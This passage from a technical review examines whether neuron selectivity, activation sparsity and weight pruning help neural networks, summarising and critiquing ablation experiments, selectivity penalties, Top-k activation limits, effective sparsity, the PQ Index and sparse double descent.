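Inactive neurons explain part of the trend within layers. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had almost no effect. Any score that is zero for inactive neurons would do well in this layer, even if it couldn't rank the active ones. In the fourth layer, about 100 of the best neurons were enough for full accuracy, but roughly 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify, which suggests that many neurons carried the same information.

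Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also looked at each layer separately and still found a negative relationship in the early layers. Batch normalisation may account for some of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear link between their scores and importance in networks trained with it, or in sigmoid networks.

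### Translation and the sentiment neuron

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked neurons in translation models by how closely their activations matched those of a neuron in another, separately trained model. Removing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches a human one, by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. This ranking wasn't based on selectivity, however. When the researchers instead ranked neurons by how much they helped to identify parts of speech or word meanings, removing the top ones did less damage to translation.

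They also trained a classifier to identify parts of speech in English from the translation model's neurons. They kept only some of the neurons and tested the classifier both as it was and after retraining it:

| Neurons kept | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The bottom 10% of neurons contain most of the information needed for the task, although the classifier performs poorly with only those neurons unless it is retrained. Ablation without retraining measures how much the existing classifier relies on the removed neurons, while retraining measures how much information the remaining neurons contain.

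OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* describes a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons that learned to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of these neurons strongly indicated whether a review was positive or negative.

*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) reports results for new sentiment classifiers trained on the network's neurons, with and without the sentiment neuron. On a standard set of movie reviews, accuracy was 91.76% with all the neurons and 91.87% without the sentiment neuron. On three other datasets, leaving it out lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The sentiment neuron alone gave 88.52% on the movie reviews, which is high for a single neuron, but most random groups of 100 neurons did better.

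The sentiment neuron is therefore nearly sufficient for classifying reviews, but not necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the input to new classifiers, which could learn to use the other neurons instead. Their experiment can't show whether the language model itself relies on the neuron to predict text.

### Selective neurons in large language models

In recent language models, the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the neurons to remove. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from brain imaging. They looked for units more active on stories about false beliefs than on stories about outdated photographs, and for units more active on hard arithmetic than on easy arithmetic. Then they set the top 1% to zero in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

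Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the units selective for a skill damaged that skill no more than removing random units did. Removing the arithmetic units even hurt performance on false-belief questions more than removing the false-belief units did. But the study used only ten stories of each type, and its units were coordinates of the hidden states between transformer blocks, not feed-forward neurons, so the result is weak evidence about selective neurons in the strict sense.

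Removing selective units had a clearer effect in tests of grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most relevant to a grammatical rule in seven models. Accuracy on judging that rule fell by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% when random units were removed. However, a random group isn't always a sufficient control. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that a few outlier neurons could explain an earlier report of a "language network", and that setting neurons to zero can damage a model for reasons unrelated to those neurons' importance.

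In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how active they were. They took two versions of a problem with different answers and multiplied the change in a neuron's activation between the versions by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. This product approximates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation between the two versions.

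Han and colleagues tested 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Replacing the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains, so the neurons' effects were specialised. This doesn't contradict the weak results for selectivity, because the researchers chose the neurons for their influence on the answer rather than for their selectivity.

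*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared the two ways of choosing neurons that favour Chinese or English. Ranking neurons by activation times gradient gave a significant Chinese-specific effect in all 17 models, but no reliable effect for English. Ranking them by activation alone gave a significant effect in seven of nine models for Chinese and in seven of nine for English. A researcher who used only one ranking could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which language has its own neurons.

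Ait Hou and Hwa removed neurons that distinguish two senses of a word by setting each one's activation to its mean. In models with up to 345 million parameters, this changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as removing the same number of random neurons or of neurons that don't distinguish the senses. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1, and the changes were tiny in absolute terms.

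The damage in GPT-2 was partly specific to the senses the removed neurons were selective for. Removing neurons selective for one group of senses raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with those senses and by 0.10 on sentences with the other senses. Removing neurons selective for the other group raised perplexity on that group's sentences by only 0.55. Removing random neurons lowered perplexity on the same sentences by 0.64, so the 0.55 increase is hard to distinguish from noise.

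### Redundancy and finished networks

Importance scores for single neurons may not be repeatable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) estimated how much neurons contribute to reasoning on two halves of the data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of about 100 neurons. If a ranking of importance is mostly noise, no measure of selectivity can correlate strongly with it, even if selective neurons are useful.

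Even precise measurements can understate a feature's importance when many units carry it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single readable unit hardly changed a language model's predictions. The paper attributes this to training, which spreads each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once. Some networks are much less redundant. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) studied 20 recurrent networks trained on Italian, with 1,300 units each. When a distracting noun differed in gender from the noun that determined agreement, removing three units reduced accuracy on gender agreement to 52–56%, close to chance.

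A large effect from removing a neuron doesn't show that the network had to develop it. Leavitt and Morcos point out that the rest of the network learned its weights while the neuron was present. Removing the neuron may impair the network only because later layers depend on its output, even if the network could have learned the task without it. Conversely, a neuron that is redundant in the trained network may have been useful earlier in training.

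A network can adapt to ablation if it is trained further. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) disabled neurons selective for the person or thing performing an action, and then fine-tuned the models to identify such roles. Performance on that role fell by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smaller models, but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones. The paper suggests that the neurons had been interfering with the task in the larger models. But all four models had already formed these neurons during their original training, and the rest of their weights had developed alongside them. To test whether a network needs selective neurons to learn a task, researchers have to prevent them from forming during training.

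## Experiments that train networks to be more or less selective or sparse

Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on class selectivity to the training loss of three image classifiers to keep selective neurons from forming. Neurons became far less selective with little loss of accuracy, and one network improved. When they reversed the sign of the penalty to reward selectivity, accuracy fell in all three networks. Later work found an exception at the very start of training. Other researchers have controlled activation sparsity during training in a similar way.

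### A selectivity term in the training loss

The class selectivity index (SI) changes smoothly with a network's weights, so the usual training algorithm can push it up or down while it reduces errors. Leavitt and Morcos compute the SI of every feature map, average it over the $U_l$ feature maps in layer $l$, and then average over the $L$ layers:

$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l}\mathrm{SI}_{l,u}, \qquad \text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

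Averaging within each layer first prevents the later layers, which have more feature maps, from dominating the result. The output layer is excluded because each of its neurons stands for one class and has to be selective.

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. With $\alpha=-1$, an average SI of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and lowering the average to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13. For comparison, a network that gives 200 classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$.

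During training, they compute SI on one batch at a time (the images the network processes in a single training step). For Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, a batch had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. With so few images per class, chance inflates SI considerably, and a neuron that is active on a random 10% of images would score around 0.5. The penalty therefore also applies to neurons that respond to few images, even if their responses are unrelated to class.

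### Lower and higher selectivity

For each value of $\alpha$, Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds. They tested ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

| Network | SI without penalty | SI with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
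| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% without a penalty to 53.60% at $\alpha=-1$. It returned to the no-penalty level at $\alpha=-3$ and fell further once the average SI dropped below about 0.10.

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy much more. Even the smallest reward tested, $\alpha=0.1$, significantly lowered accuracy in all three networks. At $\alpha=5$, ResNet18's accuracy had fallen to about 25%, and ResNet20's fell even faster.

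The 2-point gain does not by itself show that selectivity is harmful, because it is measured against training without a penalty, and many penalties improve test accuracy by making it harder to fit the training images too closely. Neither of the CIFAR-10 networks gained accuracy.

The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers was enough to improve ResNet18. Penalising it in only the last three raised accuracy by less than half a point, and this gain disappeared by $\alpha=-0.4$. In ResNet20, penalising it in the last three layers lowered accuracy. Selectivity thus seems more useful near the output. But rewarding it in the last three layers also lowered accuracy, even though the layer after them has to be selective.

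### Selectivity in combinations of neurons

A network can have unselective neurons and still contain selective combinations of them. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and neuron B has 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. Each has an SI of 0.2. But the next layer can easily compute $3A-2B$, which is 5 for cats and 0 for dogs and so has an SI of 1. A penalty on the selectivity of single neurons might therefore move selectivity into such combinations instead of removing it.

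Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-matching linear combinations of two sets of activations and compares those, so rotating the activations doesn't change the result. In ResNet18, penalised networks differed more from unpenalised ones than from each other at every $\alpha$ except −0.1. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the activations, but this comparison can't show that the difference was in selectivity.

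In a second, more direct check, they searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that gave the highest average SI on validation images, then measured the SI of the rotated activations on test images. This SI also fell as the penalty became stronger, but it always stayed above the average for single neurons.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest SI found barely changed. This is almost unavoidable in an accurate classifier, because its output neurons are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations and have to tell the classes apart. The experiments show that a classifier needs selective combinations of neurons near its output, even though single neurons don't need to be very selective.

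A network could also lower its SI by adding a constant to all of a neuron's activations, but this can't explain the whole effect. The search for the best rotation subtracts each column's minimum before computing SI, which removes any such constant. The penalty also lowered precision, which adding a constant doesn't affect.

### Separating selectivity from sparsity

A neuron that is silent on nearly every image can have a very high SI. Rewarding selectivity might therefore have lowered accuracy by silencing neurons.

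To test this, Leavitt and Morcos counted how many images activated each feature map. Accuracy fell before most feature maps became sparse by this measure. In ResNet20 at $\alpha=0.7$, accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, but most feature maps were still active on more than 80% of images. In ResNet18, more than a tenth of feature maps were inactive on at least half of the images only at $\alpha\ge 10$, and accuracy had already dropped by more than 4 points at much lower $\alpha$.

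The check doesn't rule out sparsity within a feature map. A map counts as active on an image if it is nonzero at even one position, so it could become zero at most positions and still count as active on every image.

Dead neurons could also have caused the collapse in accuracy, because they reduce the network's capacity and rewarding selectivity produced many of them in ResNet20. A ReLU neuron is dead if its weighted sum is negative on every training image. It then receives no gradient, so it usually stays dead. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, which has a nonzero slope for negative sums. This eliminated dead neurons, but accuracy still collapsed.

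### Selectivity at the start of training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, by Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, investigated why networks develop selective neurons if they can do without them. It tracked SI while ResNet-50 learned to classify ImageNet photographs. SI rose sharply in all four of the network's modules (groups of layers) during the first epoch, mostly within the first 2,000 training steps. In the first three modules, it then fell quickly over three to five epochs and slowly levelled off, but it stayed high in the last.

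The selective neurons also seemed to matter more early in training. In the first and third modules, removing the most selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, but even in the early epochs, removing random neurons did more damage.

Ranadive and colleagues suspect that selective neurons begin as crude shortcuts. Early in training, the activations of early and late layers were unusually similar, as expected if the network were nearly linear. Late layers could then pass on whatever class information the early layers had found. The similarity is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

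They then penalised selectivity in the first three modules with $\alpha=-20$, starting and stopping at different times:

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From epoch 0 onward | Much lower, with no recovery within 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Close to normal |
| First four epochs only | Back to normal by about epoch 20 |

ResNet18 and ResNet34 also did worse when the penalty started at epoch 0 than when it started at epoch 5. Rewarding selectivity during the early epochs, or during just one of them, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy too.

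These results qualify the claim that selectivity is unnecessary. Networks may need selective neurons in their early and middle layers to learn from random weights, even though they may not need them once trained. At $\alpha=-1$, however, it made little difference whether the penalty began at epoch 0, at epoch 5 or not at all. Only strong suppression was harmful, which is compatible with what Leavitt and Morcos found at moderate strengths.

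I doubt that the first epoch is as critical as Ranadive and colleagues conclude. When a penalty suppressed selective neurons for four epochs and then stopped, the network recovered. If those neurons had to develop in the first epoch, the harm should have lasted. The network seems to need some time without a strong penalty, but that time can come later. Most of the comparisons also ended at epoch 20, rather than the normal 90, so they provide little evidence about final accuracy.

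The penalty was also extremely strong. At $\alpha=-20$, an average SI of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, almost as much as the cross-entropy of a network that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes equal probability (6.9). At the start of training, a network could greatly reduce its loss by making its neurons respond equally to everything, without learning to recognise anything.

Another problem arises if the researchers computed the penalty on single batches, as in the original method. Their standard batch of 256 images would typically cover about 226 of the 1,000 classes, most with one image each, so a class average would usually be the response to a single image. A neuron active on a random 10% of images, regardless of class, would get an SI of about 0.8 on such a batch. The penalty would therefore discourage almost any difference between a neuron's responses to different images. Suppressing selectivity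 from epoch 0 might then harm learning because the neurons can't distinguish images, rather than because they can't be selective for classes.

### Adversarial and natural perturbations

Selectivity can affect a network's robustness as well as its accuracy on clean test images. Ranadive and colleagues summarise a follow-up to the original penalty experiments, which found that more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image designed to cause an error. Less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic perturbations, such as noise or blur.

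The follow-up also found that the less selective a network was, the more dimensions its early layers used, and the less its neurons' sensitivity to input changes varied across neurons and images. The suggested explanation is that in less selective networks, more neurons take part consistently in each decision, which gives an attacker more to exploit.

These findings make it hard to call selectivity good or bad in general. A penalty that helps a network handle blurry photographs may also make the network easier to attack, and a test on clean images would show neither effect.

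### Keeping only the strongest activations

Activation sparsity is easier to control than selectivity, because a researcher can set it directly. Li and colleagues built Top-k Transformers, which keep only the $k$ largest activations in each feed-forward layer and set the rest to zero, both during and after training. They trained the image model ViT with $k=128$, which allows at most 4.2% of the 3,072 neurons in a layer to be active. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, the results were:

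| Test | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| 40% of training labels random | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| 80% of training labels random | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Gaussian noise in test images | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Impulse noise in test images | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Shot noise in test images | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 8.42% | 7.48% |

Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 80% of them right, its calibration error on that group is 10 percentage points.

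On clean images, the difference of 0.02 points amounts to about ten of the 50,000 photographs, so the extra sparsity neither helped nor hurt. It helped only when the training labels or test images were corrupted. Li and colleagues used the ordinary ViT's settings without retuning them, which makes the gains more impressive.

An ordinary ViT with ReLU finishes training with about 6.3% of its neurons active, or 194 per layer, so a limit of 128 (4.2%) removes only about a third of the active neurons on average. The limit has a much larger effect at the start of training, when about half the neurons would otherwise be active, and on images that activate unusually many neurons.

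With 80% random labels, the ordinary ViT began to overfit after about 45,000 steps, while the Top-128 version kept improving on new images until the end of training. Stopping the ordinary ViT earlier would have narrowed the 5.45-point difference.

This result is the opposite of the correlation among ordinary ViTs, which mostly became sparser as their labels got worse. When Li and colleagues imposed sparsity on networks trained on equally bad labels, the networks generalised better. Both findings can be true, because bad labels may increase sparsity while a limit on active neurons makes those labels harder to memorise.

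The choice of $k$ affects accuracy. On a larger, 21,000-class version of ImageNet, accuracy fell by around 0.3 points even at $k=256$. The 3-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 lost about as much at $k=128$.

### Alternating between dense and sparse

Wang (2026), in *Joint Training Across Multiple Activation Sparsity Regimes*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 while repeatedly tightening and relaxing a limit on how many activations it kept. In each layer with a limit, the network kept a fraction $r$ of the activations for each image, and $r$ started at 1.

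Wang tried two schedules. The first lowered $r$ by 0.01 every epoch and reset it to 1 when a running average of training accuracy fell by 1 point from one epoch to the next. The second multiplied $r$ by 0.98 every epoch and reset it when smoothed training accuracy was more than 20 points below its best value. Both improved the best test accuracy:

| Training | Best test accuracy | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
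| No limit | 86.9% | Not stated |
| First schedule | 87.97% | 295 |
| Second schedule | 88.02% | 164 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the random seed could account for some of the difference of about 110 test images. Wang also reports the best test accuracy over 500 epochs, and a schedule that makes accuracy fluctuate is more likely to produce an unusually high value, even if the average is no better. The network was trained without data augmentation, dropout or weight decay, so many other ways to reduce overfitting might have helped as much.

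The best accuracies came after the limit had relaxed, not when the network was sparsest. Wang suggests that alternating between dense and sparse activity leads to a more robust solution. The result therefore supports alternating, but provides little evidence about whether a sparser network generalises better.

The limit also had no effect for part of each cycle, because ReLU already sets many activations to zero. If half of them are zero, keeping the largest 50% changes nothing. The first schedule would take 50 epochs to lower the limit to 50%, and the second would take about 35. Wang acknowledges that the nominal limit differs from the actual share of nonzero activations, and recommends reporting both.

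### Tests on larger and newer models

*Spark Transformer*, the largest of these tests, used the training recipe of Google's language model Gemma-2 with a target of 8% active neurons. The resulting model closely matches the ordinary model with the same number of parameters on standard benchmarks.

The model selects neurons by estimating a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 8% of them are more than 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The model subtracts the threshold from the scores that exceed it and sets the rest to zero. This method is much faster than sorting the scores.

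The researchers also trained simpler versions of Gemma-2, with ReLU, squared ReLU, or a top-k limit after GELU, for one sixth of the usual training. Each gave a worse trade-off between computation and training loss than the new feed-forward design, which uses part of a layer's input to choose the neurons and the rest to compute their values. The full model also lets each token draw information from at most 256 others. It shows that a good language model can work with 8% of its neurons active, but the other changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of sparsity.

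*Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* describes a gentler method with no fixed limit. It replaces ReLU with a function that equals $x + x^2/2$ for positive $x$ and zero otherwise, adds trainable biases to each feed-forward layer's input, and keeps the scale of that input from becoming too small. The shares of active neurons on test data were:

| Model and data | Active, ordinary | Active, modified | Performance, ordinary → modified |
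|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 8.7% | 5.5% | 77.35% → 76.77% accuracy |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.1% | 79.75% → 79.82% accuracy |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54.81% → 54.60% accuracy |
| ViT-Base, LAION | 9.2% | 7.5% | 0.984 → 1.067 loss |
| T5-Base, C4 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 4.88 → 4.78 loss |

The share of active neurons fell by 18% to 54%, with no consistent effect on performance. Accuracy changed by less than a point in the three classifiers. Loss improved for T5 but got worse for the model trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images. The researchers trained each model once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. They attribute T5's improvement to the extra biases and the new activation function, which could help the model without any change in sparsity.

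Adding the same changes to an already trained ViT was less successful. After fine-tuning, 10.2% of the modified network's neurons were active and its accuracy was 74.46%, compared with 12.2% and 77.17% after ordinary fine-tuning. The modified network was denser and less accurate than the ViT had been before any fine-tuning.

### Side effects of changing the training

Training a network to change one property also changes others. Rewarding selectivity produced dead neurons in ResNet20, and some of the ResNet18 networks with a selectivity term took 51 epochs instead of 35 to reach 95% of their best accuracy. A top-k limit also changes which neurons are trained on each example, because the neurons it sets to zero receive no gradient.

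These side effects matter less when the question is whether a network *needs* a property. An accurate VGG16 with an average SI of 0.03 shows that image classifiers can work without highly selective neurons, regardless of how the penalty produced it. A ResNet18 with high selectivity and 25% accuracy shows that selectivity doesn't guarantee good performance. But neither network shows that selectivity itself lowers accuracy, which would require ruling out the penalty's other effects.

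Huesmann and colleagues raised accuracy in some networks by penalising sparse activations, while Wang raised it by periodically forcing activations to be sparse. These results don't contradict each other, because the networks and measures were different. But both interventions make it harder to fit the training data, which could account for much of the gain in each case.

A better control would keep the intervention and change only its target. For the selectivity penalty, a researcher could shuffle the labels within each batch before computing SI. The formula, penalty strength and number of images per class would stay the same, but the penalty would no longer target real classes. If accuracy changed just as much, class selectivity would not be the cause. For a top-k limit, the researcher could silence the same number of active neurons at random instead of the weakest ones.

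## Weight sparsity and pruning

Researchers can often prune an image classifier by setting 80% to 90% of its weights to zero without lowering its test accuracy, and accuracy sometimes rises slightly. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether trained networks that tolerate heavy pruning generalise better than those that don't, and whether pruning a network makes it generalise better.

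### Why trained weights are almost never zero

Almost any ordinarily trained network has a weight sparsity of about 0% if only exact zeros are counted. ReLU turns every negative input into an exact zero, but nothing similar happens to weights. They start at random values and move in small steps, so a weight may cross zero but will hardly ever land on it. Weight decay doesn't change this, because it only shrinks each weight by a small percentage per step. With the settings that *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie et al., 2022) used for ResNet-18, a weight that received no other updates would finish training at about 4% of its initial value.

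To measure weight sparsity, a researcher has to either count the weights below a cutoff or prune the network. A cutoff on weights is sensitive to rescaling, just as a cutoff on activations is. Pruning fixes selected weights at exactly zero. Magnitude pruning selects the weights with the smallest absolute values. Some other methods estimate each weight's effect on the loss by multiplying the weight by its gradient, and others select weights at random.

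One-shot pruning removes all the selected weights at once, while iterative pruning alternates between removing some weights and retraining the rest. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 10.7% are left after ten rounds and 1.2% after twenty.

The first pruning methods, from around 1990, used second derivatives of the loss to estimate how much each weight mattered. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) review the field in *Sparsity in Deep Learning* and conclude that sparse networks generalise as well as the dense originals, if not better. That is a fair description of moderate pruning, but how well a pruned network generalises depends on the number of weights removed, the retraining method, and the number of wrong training labels.

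### Nominal and effective sparsity

Nominal sparsity is the share of weights that pruning has removed. If layer $\ell$ had $d_\ell$ weights and $k_\ell$ are left, its own sparsity and the global sparsity of the network are

$$s_\ell = 1-\frac{k_\ell}{d_\ell}, \qquad s = 1-\frac{\sum_\ell k_\ell}{\sum_\ell d_\ell}.$$

The largest layers dominate global sparsity. LeNet-300-100, a small classifier for handwritten digits, has 235,200 weights in its first layer, 30,000 in its second and 1,000 in its last. Removing the last 1,000 gives a global sparsity of only 0.4%, but the output no longer depends on the image. Pruning methods that rank the weights of all layers together can remove an entire layer, which researchers call layer collapse.

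Less complete damage can also leave weights without a function. Vysogorets and Kempe (2021), in *Connectivity Matters*, propose measuring *effective* sparsity, which also counts the surviving weights that no longer connect the input to the output. Take a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, so that it starts with 15 weights:

| Hidden neuron | Incoming weights left | Outgoing weights left | Weights still in use |
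|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 5 |

Pruning has removed 5 of the 15 weights, so nominal sparsity is 33%, both globally and in each layer. But neuron A sends its activation nowhere, and neuron B receives nothing to send. Only the five weights of neuron C affect the output, so effective sparsity is 67%. (If B had a bias, it would send a constant, which one could add to the output biases instead.)

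The difference is much larger in heavily pruned networks. Suppose we randomly remove 99% of the weights in each layer of LeNet-300-100, which leaves about 2,660. Each neuron in the second hidden layer had ten outgoing weights, so it loses all ten with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. Weights into the neurons that lose all ten no longer affect the output, and this disconnects about 91% of the first hidden layer. Only about 250 weights still lie on a path from input to output. The network is therefore roughly 1,000 times smaller than the original, rather than the nominal 100 times, which agrees with what Vysogorets and Kempe measured.

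Comparing pruning methods by effective rather than nominal sparsity can also change which one looks best. SynFlow, which prunes before training, scores each weight by the strength of all the paths through it and removes weights over 100 rounds. A disconnected weight scores zero and is removed in the next round, so SynFlow's nominal and effective sparsity are practically equal. On LeNet-300-100, SynFlow was more accurate than another method, SNIP, at the same nominal sparsity, but Vysogorets and Kempe found that this advantage disappeared when they compared the two at the same effective sparsity.

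The distinction hardly matters at moderate sparsity. If pruning randomly removes half the weights, a neuron with ten outgoing weights has only a 0.1% chance of losing them all.

### The PQ Index

Nominal and effective sparsity describe how much pruning has already removed. Diao and colleagues designed the PQ Index to estimate how much more a network can lose. For $d$ weights and $0<p<q$, it is

$$I_{p,q}(w) = 1 - d^{\,1/q-1/p}\,\frac{\lVert w\rVert_p}{\lVert w\rVert_q}, \qquad \lVert w\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_i |w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

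A higher value means that fewer weights account for most of the total. Suppose pruning keeps the $r$ largest weights, and the $p$-th powers of the removed weights add up to at most $\eta$ times those of the kept ones. Diao and colleagues prove that

$$r \ge d\,(1+\eta)^{-q/(q-p)}\,(1-I_{p,q})^{pq/(q-p)}.$$

With $p=1$, $q=2$ and $\eta=0$, the bound becomes $r \ge d(1-I)^2$. For the weights (8, 1, 1, 0), the index is 0.38 and the bound is 1.5, so pruning should keep at least two weights. Their algorithm trains the network, uses the bound to decide how many of the smallest weights to remove, resets the remaining weights to their initial values and trains again. On FashionMNIST, the version with $p=1$ and $q=2$ reached about the same accuracy after 10 rounds as standard iterative pruning after 25.

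The bound limits how many weights to remove, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will still work afterwards. Even a long list of random values from a normal distribution has an index of about 0.20, so the algorithm would remove 36% of them.

Diao and colleagues also expect the index to fall while pruning removes redundant weights, rise when the network starts to underfit, and fall again when accuracy collapses. Their experiments broadly support this pattern, though they acknowledge that it lacks a theoretical justification. The pattern makes the index hard to use as a warning, because the index falls both when pruning is harmless and when accuracy collapses. A researcher would need the earlier values to distinguish the two cases.

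The index falls partly because it covers only the surviving weights, and removing the smallest makes the rest more even. For instance, dropping the zero from (8, 1, 1, 0) lowers the index from 0.38 to 0.29. The index also worked less well at high sparsity when Diao and colleagues computed it over the whole network, because the first layer's weights were on a different scale from the others. Computing it separately for each neuron gave more stable results.

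### Why pruning can raise test accuracy

One traditional explanation is that a smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training examples. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, tested this by separating the two parts of iterative pruning, which removes weights but also trains the network for much longer. They compared pruned networks with unpruned ones trained for just as long, and with narrower networks trained for the normal time. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the test errors were:

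| Random training labels | Ordinary network | Pruned | Unpruned, longer training | Narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6% | 5.9% | About the same as pruned | 6.7% |
| 15% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 31.5% | 15.5% | 28.2% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 62.7% | 25.5% | 59.5% | 26.8% |

Each pruned result is for the sparsity that gave the lowest validation error. With clean labels, pruning lowered test error by only 0.3 to 0.7 points in the four smaller networks tested. Longer training without pruning did at least as well, so the gain did not require removing weights.

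When many labels are wrong, however, having fewer weights helps much more than training longer, which helps only a little. This holds whether the researcher prunes the network or makes it narrower from the start, and the choice of which weights to prune matters little. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 with 60% random labels, test error was 61.0% without pruning, 55.8% with magnitude pruning and 53.6% with random pruning.

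The pruned networks did better because they fitted the wrong labels less closely. Before pruning, VGG-16's average training loss was at most 0.13 higher on mislabelled examples than on the others, but after pruning it was 1.38 to 2.97 higher. Jin, Carbin and colleagues also trained unpruned networks on only the examples that a pruned network had classified correctly. With 60% random labels, this reduced VGG-16's test error to 17.8%, compared with 25.5% for the pruned network. Pruning thus seems to help by making the network ignore bad examples, and a full-sized network can benefit just as much if someone removes those examples first. Li and colleagues' limit on active neurons, which helped most when many labels were random, may work similarly.

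Pruning harms a network beyond a certain sparsity, which varies between networks. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, VGG-16 still outperformed its unpruned version at 99.1% sparsity, but the highest sparsity at which ResNet20 did so was 83.2%.

*Pruning Before Training May Improve Generalization, Provably* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in theory for networks pruned before training. Up to a certain threshold, removing more weights improves a guarantee on generalisation. At some much higher level of pruning, a network can still bring its training loss close to zero by memorising noise, but it does no better than random guessing on new data.

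### Sparse double descent

Between mild and extreme pruning, test accuracy doesn't always change smoothly. He, Xie and colleagues trained networks on partly wrong labels, removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round, and retrained. As sparsity increased, test accuracy often fell, recovered and then fell again. They call this *sparse double descent* and divide it into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
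|---|---|---|
| Light | Close to the unpruned network's | Close to the unpruned network's |
| Critical | Still high, about to fall | Falls, then begins to recover |
| Sweet | Lower | Rises to a peak |
| Collapsed | Falls sharply | Falls sharply |

The critical phase occurs around the point where the network has barely enough weights left to fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones. When more labels are wrong, the network reaches this point at a lower sparsity, and the sweet phase moves to a higher sparsity, generally above 90%. The pattern appeared with magnitude, gradient-based and random pruning, so a poor choice of weights to remove can't fully explain it.

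Anyone who tests only a few sparsity levels could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Comparing an unpruned network with one in the critical phase would suggest that sparsity harms generalisation, while comparing it with one in the sweet phase would suggest that sparsity helps.

He, Xie and colleagues rarely saw this pattern without added label noise, and it describes accuracy at the end of training. When they instead took the best test accuracy from any epoch, accuracy dipped only slightly in the critical phase and generally rose with pruning until early in the sweet phase. Stopping training at the right time would therefore avoid most of the drop in accuracy.

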